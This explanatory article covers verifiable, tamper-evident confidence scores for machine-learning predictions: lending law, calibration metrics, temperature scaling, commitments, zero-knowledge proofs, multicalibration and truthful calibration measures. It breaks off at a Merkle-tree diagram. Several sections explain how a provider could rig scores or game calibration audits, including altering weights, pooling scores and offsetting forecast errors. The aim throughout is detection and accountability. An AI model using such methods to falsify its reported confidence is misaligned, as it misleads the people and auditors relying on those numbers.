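# Verifiable and tamper-evident confidence estimates for machine learning predictions

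## Confidence scores, who might alter them, and the tools for checking them

A confidence score is a number meant to give the probability that a machine learning model's prediction is right. Lenders, hospitals and software agents use these scores to decide when to act on a prediction and when to pass the case to a person. The company that runs the model usually computes the score privately, so everyone else has to trust it. Research on verifiable and tamper-evident confidence tries to replace some of that trust with evidence, using records that make later changes detectable, cryptographic proofs about computations, and statistical tests of scores against outcomes.

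Suppose a lender uses a model to predict whether loan applicants will repay. When its confidence is below 80%, the model returns no prediction, which researchers call abstention, and the lender asks for more documents or hands the file to an analyst. One applicant gets a confidence score of 77%, waits through the review and does not get a loan. What could this applicant check?

In the European Union, an applicant can demand an explanation of an automated credit rating. CDBF's *The credit scoring company must not disclose its algorithm*, a Swiss legal commentary, describes the case that clarified this right. A mobile phone operator refused an Austrian customer a contract worth 10 euros a month because of an automated rating by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet. In February 2025 the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that the agency must describe the procedure and principles it actually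 applied. If the agency computed one result and told the customer another, the customer has a right to know about the discrepancy, according to Mondaq's *CJEU issues judgment on balancing the right of access*. Trade secrecy does not stop the agency from showing the disputed material to a court or authority, which then weighs each side's interests.

In the United States, Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, also requires lenders to give reasons for denying credit. The American Bar Association's *Adverse Action Notice Compliance Considerations for Creditors That Use AI* explains that a lender cannot just tell the applicant that the score was too low. But the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which issues the regulation, removed its "effects test" in a final rule of 22 April 2026, noted in CFPB's *12 CFR Part 1002*. That test had allowed a finding of discrimination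 based on unequal results. Without it, a complaint under this law depends much more on whether somebody meant to disadvantage the applicant, which is very hard to infer from a score.

In both places the applicant receives the lender's own account. Nothing in it lets the applicant confirm that the model really produced 77%.

### Where the number comes from

A neural network that sorts cases into classes first computes one raw number per class, the logit. The softmax function then turns the logits $z_1, \dots, z_K$ into positive numbers that add up to one:

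$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j}}$$

Suppose the network gives our applicant a logit of 2.4 for "repays" and 0.6 for "defaults". Since $e^{2.4} \approx 11.02$ and $e^{0.6} \approx 1.82$, the softmax value for "repays" is 11.02 / 12.84, or 85.8%. The confidence score is the larger of the two softmax values, and here it is above the threshold. (The change from 85.8% to 77% is explained below.) The formula guarantees only that the outputs are positive and sum to 1. Whether predictions at 85.8% are right 85.8% of the time has to be checked against actual outcomes.

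Language models apply the same function at every step to choose the next token, which is a word or piece of a word. Some providers let customers see the logarithm of each token's probability. In OpenAI's *Using logprobs* (2023), a model classifies a headline about a tennis champion's orchestra debut under one of four topics. It picks "Art" with a log probability of −0.028, or 97.23%, and gives "Sports" 1.39%. A longer answer is scored by adding its tokens' logarithms, which is equivalent to multiplying their probabilities, so long answers score low just because they are long. A common remedy is to use the geometric mean of the token probabilities. Two tokens at 0.9 and 0.4 have a joint probability of 0.36 and a geometric mean of 0.6.

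Token probabilities depend heavily on the text before the answer. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, held each answer fixed and changed only that text, across five open models and four sets of questions. Mean confidence was 0.149 when the answer followed the bare question and 0.732 when it followed the prompt that had originally produced it. A model's confidence in an answer is therefore defined only for a given prompt, and a provider who can choose the prompt afterwards has considerable freedom to choose the score.

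Customers often cannot see token probabilities. According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, requests for them do not work while a model's reasoning mode is on, and GPT-6 Astra has no setting that turns reasoning off. Customers can then only ask the model to state a percentage in words. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested such stated percentages from fifteen OpenAI, Anthropic and Google models on 200 multiple-choice questions with four options each. It measured the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, counting a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0. Five of the fifteen models did worse than a guesser who picks at random and always states 25%. Those models are no longer the newest, but the result is a reason not to treat a stated percentage as a measurement. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero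 and von der Wense, 2026) points out that a model's token probabilities can be reliable while its stated confidence is not, or the reverse, so one kind of score cannot stand in for the other.

A system can also express uncertainty by returning a prediction set, a list of possible answers built to contain the true one with a chosen probability.

The confidence below which the lender should abstain depends on how much an abstention costs relative to a wrong prediction. *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (Rabanser, 2025) sets out the rule, which goes back to Chow in 1957. Suppose a wrong prediction costs 1 and an abstention costs a smaller amount $c$. If the prediction is right with probability $p$, predicting costs $1-p$ on average, so the model should predict when $p \geq 1-c$ and abstain otherwise. An 80% threshold therefore suits a lender for whom a manual review costs a fifth as much as a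 wrong decision. The rule assumes that $p$ is the true probability of being right. If the scores are ten points too low, the lender reviews many files that it should have decided at once.

### Calibration, and a legitimate way to change a score

Calibration is the match between stated confidence and observed accuracy. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, write the ideal as

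$$P(\hat{Y} = Y \mid \hat{P} = p) = p \quad \text{for every } p \text{ between 0 and 1,}$$

where $\hat{Y}$ is the predicted label, $Y$ the true one and $\hat{P}$ the confidence score. Of 100 predictions made at 80%, about 80 should be right. Calibration is thus a property of many predictions together. A single applicant repays or defaults, and neither outcome can show that 77% was wrong.

To measure calibration on finite data, one groups predictions into bins of similar confidence and compares the average confidence in each bin with the share of right answers. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average of those gaps, weighted by bin size:

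$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

Here $B_m$ is the set of predictions in bin $m$, $n$ the number of all predictions, and acc and conf the accuracy and average confidence in the bin. Suppose an outsider tests the lender's model on 1,000 past loans with known outcomes:

| Confidence bin | Predictions | Average confidence | Right | Accuracy | Gap (points) | Weighted gap |
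|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50–70% | 200 | 62% | 120 | 60% | 2 | 0.4 |
| 70–90% | 300 | 78% | 279 | 93% | 15 | 4.5 |
| 90–100% | 500 | 96% | 470 | 94% | 2 | 1.0 |

The ECE is 5.9 percentage points. Most of it comes from the middle bin, where the model is right 93% of the time at an average confidence of 78%. Many people in that bin fall below the threshold and go to review, although the model's predictions for them are very reliable. Scores that are slightly off everywhere could also produce an ECE of 5.9, so the average alone is not enough to identify this problem.

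Measuring calibration requires only a confidence score for each prediction and whether it was right, but developers seldom publish the result. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense reviewed the public reports on nine recent model releases, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found no calibration figures.

Poor calibration is common and usually isn't the result of tampering. Guo and colleagues found ECE values of roughly 4 to 10% on most of the image and text tasks they tried, after ordinary training. They recommend correcting this with temperature scaling, which itself changes the scores after training. It divides every logit by a single positive number $T$, the temperature, before applying softmax. A $T$ above 1 lowers confidence by making the probabilities more even, while a $T$ below 1 raises it. The developer chooses the $T$ that maximizes the likelihood of the correct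 labels in a held-out set of examples. For a 110-layer network trained to sort images into 100 classes, temperature scaling cut the ECE from 16.53% to 1.26%.

Dividing all logits by the same positive number keeps their order, so the predicted label stays the same. With $T = 1.5$, our applicant's logits become 1.6 and 0.4, the prediction is still "repays", and the confidence drops from 85.8% to 76.9%, which is the 77% given earlier. Any temperature above about 1.3 would have put this applicant's confidence below the threshold. Accuracy tests on the predicted labels cannot detect the change, even though it decided the outcome of the application.

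### Who might alter the score, and where

The provider is the party that runs the model and reports its predictions and scores, in this case the lender. It may have reasons to raise or lower the scores. *Confidential Guardian* (Rabanser, Shamsabadi and colleagues, 2025) describes a lender that wants to keep out certain groups without openly refusing them. The lender labels these applicants "uncertain" and sends them into a review so burdensome that many give up, while regulators see few outright rejections. A company that sells a diagnostic model to hospitals is tempted to raise scores instead, since higher scores mean that doctors recheck fewer cases and the product looks more useful.

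Users are the people and institutions that rely on the score or are affected by it. The applicant wants a decision that reflects the application, and the hospital wants to know which diagnoses need a second look. They normally see only the output. An outside auditor, such as a regulator, checks the provider's claims on users' behalf and would ideally inspect everything. Providers resist this, sometimes for good reasons. The weights (the learned numbers inside the model) are valuable property, and the training data may contain private records.

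A dishonest provider can intervene at four places, and for our applicant each of them can yield the same 77%.

The crudest way to alter a confidence score is to change the reported number. For example, a lender's model might compute 85.8% but the lender records 76.9%, either at the time or months later when a complaint arrives.

Tampering with the rescaling step is less conspicuous. The lender could set $T$ to 1.5 when an honest fit would have given 1. A single temperature changes everyone's score, so it is poorly suited to targeting a particular group unless the lender secretly uses different temperatures for different applicants.

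Changing the weights gives finer control. Rabanser and colleagues prove that for any feed-forward network (the standard kind, in which signals run from input to output), one can build a second network that adds chosen non-negative amounts to the logits inside a selected region of inputs and behaves identically elsewhere. For applicants of a certain age and postcode, adding 0.6 to the "defaults" logit raises it from 0.6 to 1.2, while the "repays" logit stays at 2.4. Softmax again gives 76.9% for "repays", which remains the label.

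Finally, the lender can manipulate the data used to calibrate or audit the model. If the lender fills the held-out set with cases that the model gets confidently wrong, even a correct fitting procedure will return too high a temperature. The lender can also distort the audit by choosing the reference set, the labelled examples on which an auditor measures the model. Leaving out the 300 loans in the middle row of the table lowers the ECE from 5.9 to 2.0 points with no change to the model. Even if the lender is honest, refused applicants are the people most likely to be missing from the reference set, because nobody observes whether they would have repaid.

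### Commitments and zero-knowledge proofs

Outsiders need a way to hold the provider to one model, one temperature and one set of data without seeing them. Cryptographers do this with a commitment, a short value that fixes hidden data. Suppose the lender wants to fix its 80% threshold in January without announcing it. It joins "80" to a long random string, runs the result through a hash function, and publishes the short code that comes out. A hash function is a public procedure that turns any input into such a code, designed so that nobody can feasibly find two inputs with the same code. When a dispute arises in June, the lender reveals the threshold and the random string, and anyone can recompute the code and compare it with the published one.

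A sound commitment is binding, so the lender cannot claim in June that the threshold had been 85 without finding a second input that produces the same code. It is also hiding, meaning that the published code reveals nothing about the threshold. Hiding requires the random string, because without it a competitor could hash every whole number from 0 to 100 and see which one matched. The same procedure works for a file with billions of weights. It fixes whatever the lender puts in, so a lender can just as easily commit to a rigged model.

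Opening a commitment exposes the data, which is acceptable for a threshold but not for a provider's weights. A zero-knowledge proof lets a prover convince a verifier that a statement about hidden data is true without revealing anything else about the data. A standard illustration uses a red ball and a green ball that are otherwise identical, and a colour-blind friend who doubts that they differ. The friend holds one in each hand, puts both behind their back, swaps them or not, and shows them again. A person with normal sight then says whether the friend swapped them.

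Three properties define such a proof, and the game has all of them:

- Completeness: if the statement is true, an honest prover can convince the verifier. With balls of different colours, the prover gives the right answer every time.
- Soundness: if the statement is false, a cheating prover fails, except with a probability that can be made tiny. With two balls of the same colour the prover can only guess, and the chance of guessing right twenty times in a row is less than one in a million.
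- Zero knowledge: the verifier learns only that the statement is true. The friend ends up sure that the colours differ and still has no idea which ball is red.

For a confidence score, the hidden data are the model's weights, and the statement might be that the committed model gives 76.9% when run on this application. A proof of such a statement is called a proof of inference. Its soundness covers only that statement. If the lender altered the weights before committing to them, the proof still verifies, because the altered model does give 76.9%.

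### Four claims behind one number

When a lender says that an applicant's confidence score was 77%, it is making several claims, and evidence for one may not support the others. One is that the score is unedited, meaning that the figure in the file today is the one the lender recorded when it decided. This can be true even if the lender recorded a false figure at the start. A stronger claim is that the score was computed as claimed, from this applicant's data with the committed model and temperature. This rules out an invented number but not a rigged model.

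Checking whether the scores match outcomes requires labelled data from many cases, even with cryptographic tools. A provider can pass this check with scores that don't help users decide which predictions to doubt. For example, a model that is right on 70% of all cases and gives every prediction a score of 70% is perfectly calibrated.

The last claim is that the score was honestly produced, meaning that nobody chose the weights, the temperature or the data to push it up or down. Miscalibration does not refute this claim, because ordinary training often produces it. Rabanser and colleagues therefore treat a failed calibration audit as grounds for further investigation, not as proof of manipulation. An auditor also cannot infer motive from the score alone. Suppose one lender gets $T = 1.5$ by fitting it to representative loans, and another picks 1.5 to keep this applicant below 80%. Both report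 76.9%, and an auditor can tell them apart only by examining how each one chose the temperature.

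## What makes a confidence score correct

To call a confidence score wrong, we need some idea of what the right score would be. Suppose a model predicts "repays" for everybody, so that its score is the probability of repayment, and it gives one applicant 70%. The applicant takes out a single loan and either repays it or defaults, so it is not obvious what fact would make 70% correct and 60% incorrect.

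### What a score for one case refers to

The applicant's score could be checked against the share of similar people who repaid, but that share depends on which similarities are used. Perhaps 70% of borrowers with the same income repay, and 80% of those in the same job. Combining income, job, age and postcode might leave three people on file, too few to give a useful frequency. *Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts* (Roth, Tolbert and Weinstein, 2022) discusses this as the reference class problem, and asks what could justify preferring one of these estimates over another. *On Individual Risk* (Dawid, 2014) tries to get from group frequencies to an individual's risk and concludes that there is no entirely satisfactory way to do it. The reverse approach, from individual risks to group frequencies, seems to give essentially unique values, but they hold only relative to a specified body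 of information, and usually nobody can compute them.

Höltgen (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions*, treats every probability as the output of a prediction method, which consists of a choice about what to record and a rule for turning the record into a number. This holds even in a casino. Gamblers assume that a roulette wheel is fair and ignore everything else about it, but in the 1960s Edward Thorp and Claude Shannon recorded more and predicted better. Because a probability depends on the method, 70% and 80% can both be proper outputs for the same applicant.

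We can ask that a method's predictions be calibrated. Höltgen calls predictions calibrated on a finite set of cases if their sum equals the number of events that occur. The choice of set matters. Suppose a lender makes 50 loans of €1,000 and 50 of €10,000, all scored at 70%, and 45 of the small loans and 25 of the large ones are repaid in full. The scores correctly predicted 70 repayments, but the lender gets back €295,000 instead of the €385,000 they implied. To plan with the scores, the lender needs them to be calibrated separately for each loan size.

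None of this makes the score for one loan testable. The argument that a single outcome cannot refute it runs as follows:

1. An observation refutes a probability only if that probability made the observation impossible, or nearly so.
2. A score of 70% leaves a 30% chance of default, so neither outcome is anywhere near impossible.
3. The loan ends once, and nobody can run it again.
4. So nothing that happens to this loan can refute the score.

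A single outcome seems unable to show that a confidence score was wrong, except at the extremes. If a borrower defaults, that refutes a 100% score for repayment and is strong evidence against 99.99%. The usual solution for other scores is to collect more cases. If 100 loans each have a 70% chance of repayment and their outcomes are independent, about 70 borrowers repay, with a standard deviation of 4.6. The chance that 50 or fewer repay is about 2 in 100,000, so that result would be good evidence against the scores as a group, although it wouldn't identify which were wrong. This inference depends partly on independence, because a recession that hits all the borrowers at once could produce 50 repayments even if the scores were reasonable.

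A good track record doesn't show that a forecaster's probabilities are the true ones. Roth and colleagues compare two worlds. In one, the chance of rain is ½ every day. In the other, God selected the rainy days at random before time began, so each day's chance of rain is either 0 or 1. Outcome data can never distinguish these worlds, and a forecaster who always announces 50% has the same record in both, although 50% is the true chance only in the first.

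Roth and colleagues show that people can still contest each other's scores. Suppose two models disagree about 500 applicants, with one predicting an average repayment chance of 77% and the other 90%. If 450 of the 500 repay, the lower model is wrong about this group, and adding 13 points to its scores for these applicants cuts its average squared error on them by 0.13², or about 0.017. The two parties then look for another large group on which the models differ. Each round lowers one model's error by at least a minimum amount, so the process soon ends with two models that agree on almost everyone. This procedure guarantees agreement, but both models may still be far from the truth. For the few people on whom the models still differ, perhaps 1%, Roth and colleagues suggest a panel of experts or using the more favourable score.

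### Outcome indistinguishability

*Outcome Indistinguishability* (Dwork, Kim and colleagues, 2020) judges scores by the outcomes they simulate, rather than by whether they recover each individual's true probability. For an applicant scored at 70%, the simulation tosses a coin that lands on "repaid" 70% of the time. The scores are good if nobody can tell the simulated outcomes from the real ones.

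"Nobody" here means a chosen family $\mathcal{A}$ of procedures, called distinguishers, each of which looks at a case and outputs 1 or 0. Write $o_i^*$ for the real outcome of individual $i$, $\tilde{p}$ for the predictor and $\tilde{o}_i$ for an outcome simulated from its score. The predictor is outcome indistinguishable, up to an error $\varepsilon$, if every $A$ in the family satisfies

$$\bigl|\Pr[A(i, o_i^*; \tilde{p}) = 1] - \Pr[A(i, \tilde{o}_i; \tilde{p}) = 1]\bigr| \leq \varepsilon .$$

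For example, let $A$ output 1 when an applicant is self-employed and repaid. Suppose 20% of applicants are self-employed, 95% of them repay, and the model scores them all at 75%. $A$ outputs 1 with probability 0.19 on real data and 0.15 on simulated data. The difference is 0.04, so the model fails at $\varepsilon = 0.03$ and passes at $\varepsilon = 0.05$. A loose $\varepsilon$ can therefore allow a 20-point error in the scores of a fifth of the applicants.

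The definition has four levels, which differ in how much of the predictor the distinguisher can use. The paper illustrates them with a medical board auditing a program that predicts five-year survival:

| Level | What the board gets |
|---|---|
| No access | Patient files with outcomes, real or simulated |
| Sample access | The same, plus the program's score for each of these patients |
| Oracle access | The right to query the program on any patient, including invented ones |
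| Code access | The program's full code |

With sample access or less, one can always build a predictor only modestly more complex than the distinguishers it has to satisfy. The known constructions for oracle access are far larger. Dwork and colleagues prove that some of this increase is unavoidable, assuming a well-studied counting problem about networks is as hard as it appears. They conclude that auditors should at least be able to query a model, because they can then run much stronger tests than on historical predictions alone, with the same amount of computation.

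A score can pass at any level and still be wrong. If repayment depends on something that no efficient procedure can extract from the file, a score of ½ for everyone may pass even though each applicant's outcome was certain. A score that passed can also fail once better data is available, since a distinguisher given applicants' bank statements may succeed where one given only their incomes failed.

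### Which tests an ignorant forecaster can pass

A forecaster can build a long calibrated record without knowing anything about the outcomes, as Foster and Vohra proved in 1998. Olszewski and Sandroni (2009) recount in *A nonmanipulable test* that a person with no knowledge of the weather can produce forecasts that will eventually be calibrated on every possible sequence of rainy and dry days.

A forecaster must randomize to guarantee calibration for every possible sequence of weather. Against a fixed forecasting rule, an adversary could make it rain exactly when the forecast is below 50%, and the rule would never be calibrated. A forecaster who randomizes can track how often it rains after each forecast value. Suppose it has rained too often after forecasts of 60% and too rarely after forecasts of 70%. The forecaster picks one of these two values at random for tomorrow. Rain would worsen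 the 60% record if 60% was picked, or improve the 70% record if 70% was picked. A dry day would have the opposite effects. With suitable odds, the effects nearly cancel on average whether or not it rains, as long as the weather does not depend on the random pick.

Calibration is not the only test that an ignorant forecaster can pass. Sandroni proved in 2003 that if a perfectly informed expert is likely to pass a test, a completely ignorant one can also produce forecasts that are likely to pass, whatever the outcomes. Later work, including Shmaya's in 2008, established this for prequential tests, which use only the outcomes and the forecasts actually made along the way. The proofs treat the test as a game between the forecaster and nature. A forecaster who knew nature's probabilities could pass by reporting them. Under the right conditions, a minimax theorem then implies that a single randomized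 strategy works against every choice nature could make.

Olszewski and Sandroni explain how manipulable tests affect contracts. Suppose a client offers an expert a reward worth 1 for a theory of the weather and a penalty worth 10 if the theory fails a test, and a true expert fails 5% of the time. The expert gains 0.5 on average and accepts. If the test is manipulable, an ignorant person can do about as well and accepts too, so the client can't use the offer to tell them apart.

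Olszewski and Sandroni construct a test that an ignorant forecaster cannot be sure of passing. The forecaster must submit a complete theory in advance, including what it would forecast after sequences of events that never happen. No matter how an ignorant forecaster randomizes, there are sequences on which its theory is certain to fail. They do not claim that such a forecaster is *likely* to fail, which seriously limits the test's practical use.

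Narrowing the problem can also prevent manipulation. Sandroni and Shmaya's *A prequential test for exchangeable theories* (2013) gives a non-manipulable prequential test for forecasters who may only announce theories in which the order of outcomes carries no information. Testing a forecaster alongside a true expert also helps. *A Cardinal Comparison of Experts* (2019) describes Feinberg and Stewart's test of several forecasters at once, which a true expert always passes. When a true expert is present, an ignorant competitor has a chance of passing only on a topologically "small" set of processes.

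Unlike these forecasters, a lender scores thousands of applicants before any of them has repaid, so it cannot use earlier outcomes to adjust later scores. But it knows the overall repayment rate, which is enough for its scores to be calibrated.

### A calibrated lender that turns everyone away

Suppose that half of 1,000 applicants repay with probability 0.95 and half with probability 0.55, and that one feature, such as a record of past rent payments, distinguishes the two groups. The lender drops this feature and reports 0.75 for everybody. The scores are calibrated because 75% repay on average. But with the 80% threshold from the earlier example, the model now abstains on all 1,000 applicants.

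| | Uses the feature | Drops the feature |
|---|---|---|
| Scores | 0.95 and 0.55 | 0.75 |
| Long-run calibration error | 0 | 0 |
| Applicants above the 80% threshold | 500 | 0 |
| Variance of the scores | 0.04 | 0 |
| Average squared error | 0.1475 | 0.1875 |

Among the 500 people who lost an automatic approval, about 475 would have repaid.

*The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2018) shows how a lender could use calibrated scores to discriminate against a particular group. A bank might want to turn away Black applicants in a city where they tend to live in postcodes with high default rates, and where Black and white residents of the same postcode default equally often. If the bank scores people by postcode alone, its scores are calibrated for both groups, and it can use them to justify refusing nearly all Black applicants, including many who are creditworthy.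 The bank loses money by doing this, which is one reason to call it discrimination rather than prudence.

Pooling can also favour a group. If the average risk of white defendants is below the level at which a court detains people before trial, giving each of them that average as a score ensures that none is detained. Coarse categories make such a choice even easier to hide. Corbett-Davies and Goel construct "low", "medium" and "high" risk labels that are calibrated for two groups, although members of one group are labelled "high" at a lower true risk than members of the other. *Fair and Unbiased Algorithmic Decision Making* (2019) notes that an auditor who sees only scores and outcomes cannot identify this kind of manipulation.

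### Sharpness, proper scoring rules and multicalibration

One response is to also require sharpness, meaning scores that spread away from the overall average. Variance is a reasonable measure of sharpness in the example, and it falls from 0.04 to 0 when the lender drops the feature. Sharpness is useful only if the scores are calibrated, since anyone can report 0.99 and 0.01 at random. It is harder for an auditor to know how sharp the scores should have been, because a lender with no rent records would honestly report 0.75 for everybody.

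Proper scoring rules combine calibration and sharpness in one number. A scoring rule assigns a loss to a reported probability once the outcome is known, and it is proper if reporting the true probability minimizes the expected loss. Squared error is an example. If the true probability is $\alpha$ and the report is $p$, the expected loss is

$$\alpha(1-p)^2 + (1-\alpha)p^2 = \alpha(1-\alpha) + (p-\alpha)^2 ,$$

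which is smallest at $p = \alpha$. For the lender, pooling raises the loss from 0.1475 to 0.1875, and the difference of 0.04 is exactly the variance it threw away.

The term $\alpha(1-\alpha)$ makes the result hard to interpret. A perfect forecaster of fair coins has a loss of 0.25, while a careless forecaster of near-certain events can have a much smaller one. So a loss of 0.1875 may reflect pooling, or it may just mean that repayment is hard to predict. To tell which, the auditor needs a competing model with a lower loss on the same cases, and it can't build one without the data that the lender left out. A proper rule also doesn't bind a lender that has other interests, since the lender will accept the extra 0.04 if turning people away is worth more to it than a good result.

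*Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues, 2017) introduced multicalibration to address a similar worry, that a lender's algorithm might give a whole disadvantaged group one low score and so hurt its qualified members. A predictor is multicalibrated for a collection of groups if it is approximately calibrated within every one of them. The groups can overlap, and the collection can be very large, such as every group defined by some combination of four attributes. If it includes people with good rent records, the pooled score of 0.75 fails this requirement, because 95% of that group repay. Dwork and colleagues prove that multicalibration is essentially the same as outcome indistinguishability with sample access, described above.

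Hébert-Johnson and colleagues also show that a developer can make an existing predictor multicalibrated without losing accuracy, so a lender cannot object that the requirement would make its model worse. But the guarantee covers only groups in the chosen collection, and those must be large enough to measure and identifiable from the recorded data. If a lender deletes the rent records before the audit, auditors can no longer identify the group those records define. No predictor can be calibrated on the group of people who later turned out to repay, because that would require knowing in advance who will repay.

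### When the measure rewards a false report

The audit itself can also give the lender a reason to distort its scores. Suppose the auditor computes ECE from the reported probabilities and outcomes of two independent events whose true probabilities are 0.2 and 0.8.

Suppose two independent events have probabilities 0.2 and 0.8, and an honest forecaster reports those values, which fall in separate bins. In the first bin, the gap between the report and the outcome is 0.8 if the event happens, which has probability 0.2, and 0.2 if it doesn't. The expected gap is 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.32. It is the same in the other bin by symmetry, so the expected ECE is 0.32. If the forecaster instead reports 0.5 for both events, they share a bin. The gap is then zero when exactly one event happens and 0.5 when both or neither do, which has probability 0.32. The expected ECE is therefore 0.5 × 0.32 = 0.16,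 so the forecaster halves its expected measured error by withholding the true probabilities.

Merging bins can lower the total error but never raise it, because errors in opposite directions cancel within a merged bin. *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure* (Hartline, Hu and Wu, 2025) proves that, for the calibration measures then in use, replacing all the scores with their average never increases the error, whatever the outcomes. More data shrinks the constant score's advantage but doesn't remove it. According to *Truthful Calibration Errors for Multi-Class Prediction* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2025), with $n$ cases spread over $m$ bins, honest scores have an error from chance of order $\sqrt{m/n}$, against $\sqrt{1/n}$ for a constant score. With 100 bins, that is about ten times as much. The choice of bins can also change which model looks better. In the same paper's tests on image classifiers,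 the usual confidence error showed opposite trends with 5 and with 2,000 bins.

A calibration measure is truthful if reporting the true probabilities minimizes its expected value. The measure that Hartline and colleagues propose, averaged two-bin calibration error (ATB), splits the scores at a random point $q$ between 0 and 1, adds up the errors on each side, squares the two sums, and averages over all positions of $q$. For reports $r_t$ and outcomes $y_t$ on $T$ cases,

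$$\text{ATB} = \mathbb{E}_q\left[\frac{1}{T^2}\left(\Bigl(\sum_{r_t<q}(r_t-y_t)\Bigr)^2+\Bigl(\sum_{r_t\geq q}(r_t-y_t)\Bigr)^2\right)\right].$$

Its expected value is the sum of two parts. The first is the same formula with the true probabilities $p_t$ in place of the outcomes, which is zero for an honest report. The second is $\frac{1}{T^2}\sum_t p_t(1-p_t)$, which doesn't depend on the report. In the example, an honest forecaster therefore expects (0.16 + 0.16)/4 = 0.08. Reporting 0.5 twice also gives 0.08, because the overestimate on one event offsets the underestimate on the other. Reporting 0.3 and 0.7 gives 0.082. A dishonest report can no longer do better than an honest one, but in this case it can do equally well. Honesty is the only optimum when the auditor draws the cases at random and the forecaster has to fix its scoring rule beforehand.

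A truthful measure removes the lender's reward for pooling but does very little to expose it. On 1,000 randomly drawn applicants, the expected ATB is 0.0001475 with honest scores and 0.0001875 with the pooled score. The honest scores correctly get the lower value, but chance moves the pooling lender's result by more than six times that difference from one audit to the next. Both values go to zero as the sample grows, as they should for any measure of calibration, because both sets of scores are calibrated.

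Confidence scores in the strict sense concern only a model's top answer, so a model can change the question an auditor measures it on by changing which answer comes top. Lu and colleagues show that a truthful measure is no longer truthful when applied directly to such scores, and they fix this by adding the model's error rate divided by $n$ to the measure.

Forecasts made one after another are harder to score, because the forecaster can use earlier results to offset errors in its record. *Truthfulness of Calibration Measures* (Haghtalab, Qiao and colleagues, 2024), which first defined truthfulness for these measures, considers events in blocks of three: a fair coin toss, an event that never happens and one that always does. An honest forecaster reports ½, 0 and 1. If the coin comes up heads 55 times in 100 blocks, the difference from 50 counts as calibration error. A strategic forecaster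 also reports ½ for the toss, but if the coin lands heads, it reports ½ again for the event it knows won't happen, and if tails, for the event it knows will. Exactly half of its ½ forecasts then come true, so its calibration error is zero.

Their remedy is to measure the error on a random half or so of the forecasts, averaged over all such selections. The forecaster can no longer tell which past errors count, so it gains little by offsetting them. An honest forecaster's expected error is then at most a constant multiple of the lowest that any strategy can achieve. However, a low error on this measure does not limit the losses of people who act on the forecasts. Qiao and Zhao (2025), in *Truthfulness of Decision-Theoretic Calibration Measures*, prove that any measure that limits these losses and stays low for accurate forecasts must sometimes reward dishonesty. The conflict mostly disappears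 if the events' probabilities vary with a little random noise. For that case, they construct a measure that comes close to limiting the losses without rewarding dishonesty.

*Truthful Calibration Measures for Sequential Prediction* (Gokul, Hartline and colleagues, 2026) proves that no measure for sequential forecasts can be perfectly truthful and still separate calibrated from miscalibrated forecasts, even when the events are independent. The paper also constructs measures under which the possible gain from lying shrinks almost exponentially with the number of forecasts, so the impossibility matters little in practice over a long record. An auditor can avoid the problem by having the lender score a reference set of past loans all at once, because the lender then sees no outcomes between one score and the next.

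## Records of predictions that cannot be changed unnoticed

Comparing scores with outcomes is informative only if the scores on file are the ones the lender originally gave. A lender that can edit its files after learning who repaid can pass any calibration test by writing 99% next to the borrowers who repaid and 1% next to those who defaulted. An auditor therefore needs evidence that the scores on file were recorded before the outcomes.

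A record is tamper-evident if someone can detect a later change to it, even though nothing prevents the change. The seal on a medicine jar is tamper-evident because anyone can break it but nobody can easily restore it. A tamper-proof record is one that nobody can change at all, which is unrealistic for a file on the lender's own computers. A record is authentic if it comes from the party named on it, and correct if its contents are true. If the lender's model computes 85.8% for our applicant, but the lender writes down 77%, signs the entry and puts it in a public log a minute later, the record is authentic and tamper-evident but incorrect.

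### Committing to a score

Suppose the lender wants to be able to show later which score it gave the applicant, without publishing anything about the application now. It can use a commitment, the short value that fixes hidden data:

1. The lender joins the application, an identifier for the model, the score and a fresh random value $r$ into one string and hashes it, which gives $c = H(\text{application} \,\|\, \text{model} \,\|\, 77 \,\|\, r)$.
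2. It signs $c$ with a private key that only it holds, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key.
3. An independent timestamping service adds the current time to $c$ and signs both.
4. When the loan ends or the applicant complains, the lender reveals the four items, and anyone can hash them and compare the result with $c$.

The signature shows who made the commitment. Under the usual standard, described by Balan, Learney and Wood (2025) in *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines*, a forger who has seen many signed messages still can't feasibly sign a new one. But the lender could sign a record in June and date it January, so another party has to supply the time. A timestamp gives the latest time the lender could have made the commitment, which is the bound needed to show that a prediction came before the outcome.

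As with the 80% threshold earlier, the random value $r$ keeps outsiders from finding the score by hashing all 101 possible whole percentages and comparing the results with $c$. The lender should choose a new $r$ for each record, because reusing it would mean that opening one commitment exposes the scores in all the others. It must also store each $r$ safely, because it cannot open the commitment without it.

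The model identifier should cover more than the weights. The lender's should include the temperature, because the logits in our example were 2.4 and 0.6, and the lender could otherwise justify any score between 50% and 100% by choosing the temperature afterwards. *The Invisible Editorial Layer* (2026) proposes that a record for a language model fix the software that serves it and the settings used to process its logits and choose its words, as well as the weights.

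### Eight records under one hash

A lender with thousands of applicants can commit to all of their records at once with a Merkle tree, which combines many hashes into one. Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, in *RFC 9162*, define the version used here, in a specification from the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes technical standards for the internet. With eight prediction records, the tree looks like this:

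```
                     root
                /            \
            ABCD              EFGH
           /    \            /    \
         AB      CD        EF      GH
        /  \    /  \      /  \    /  \
       A    B  C    D    E    F  G    H
       |    |  |    |    |    |  |    |
       1    2  3    4    5    6  7    8
```

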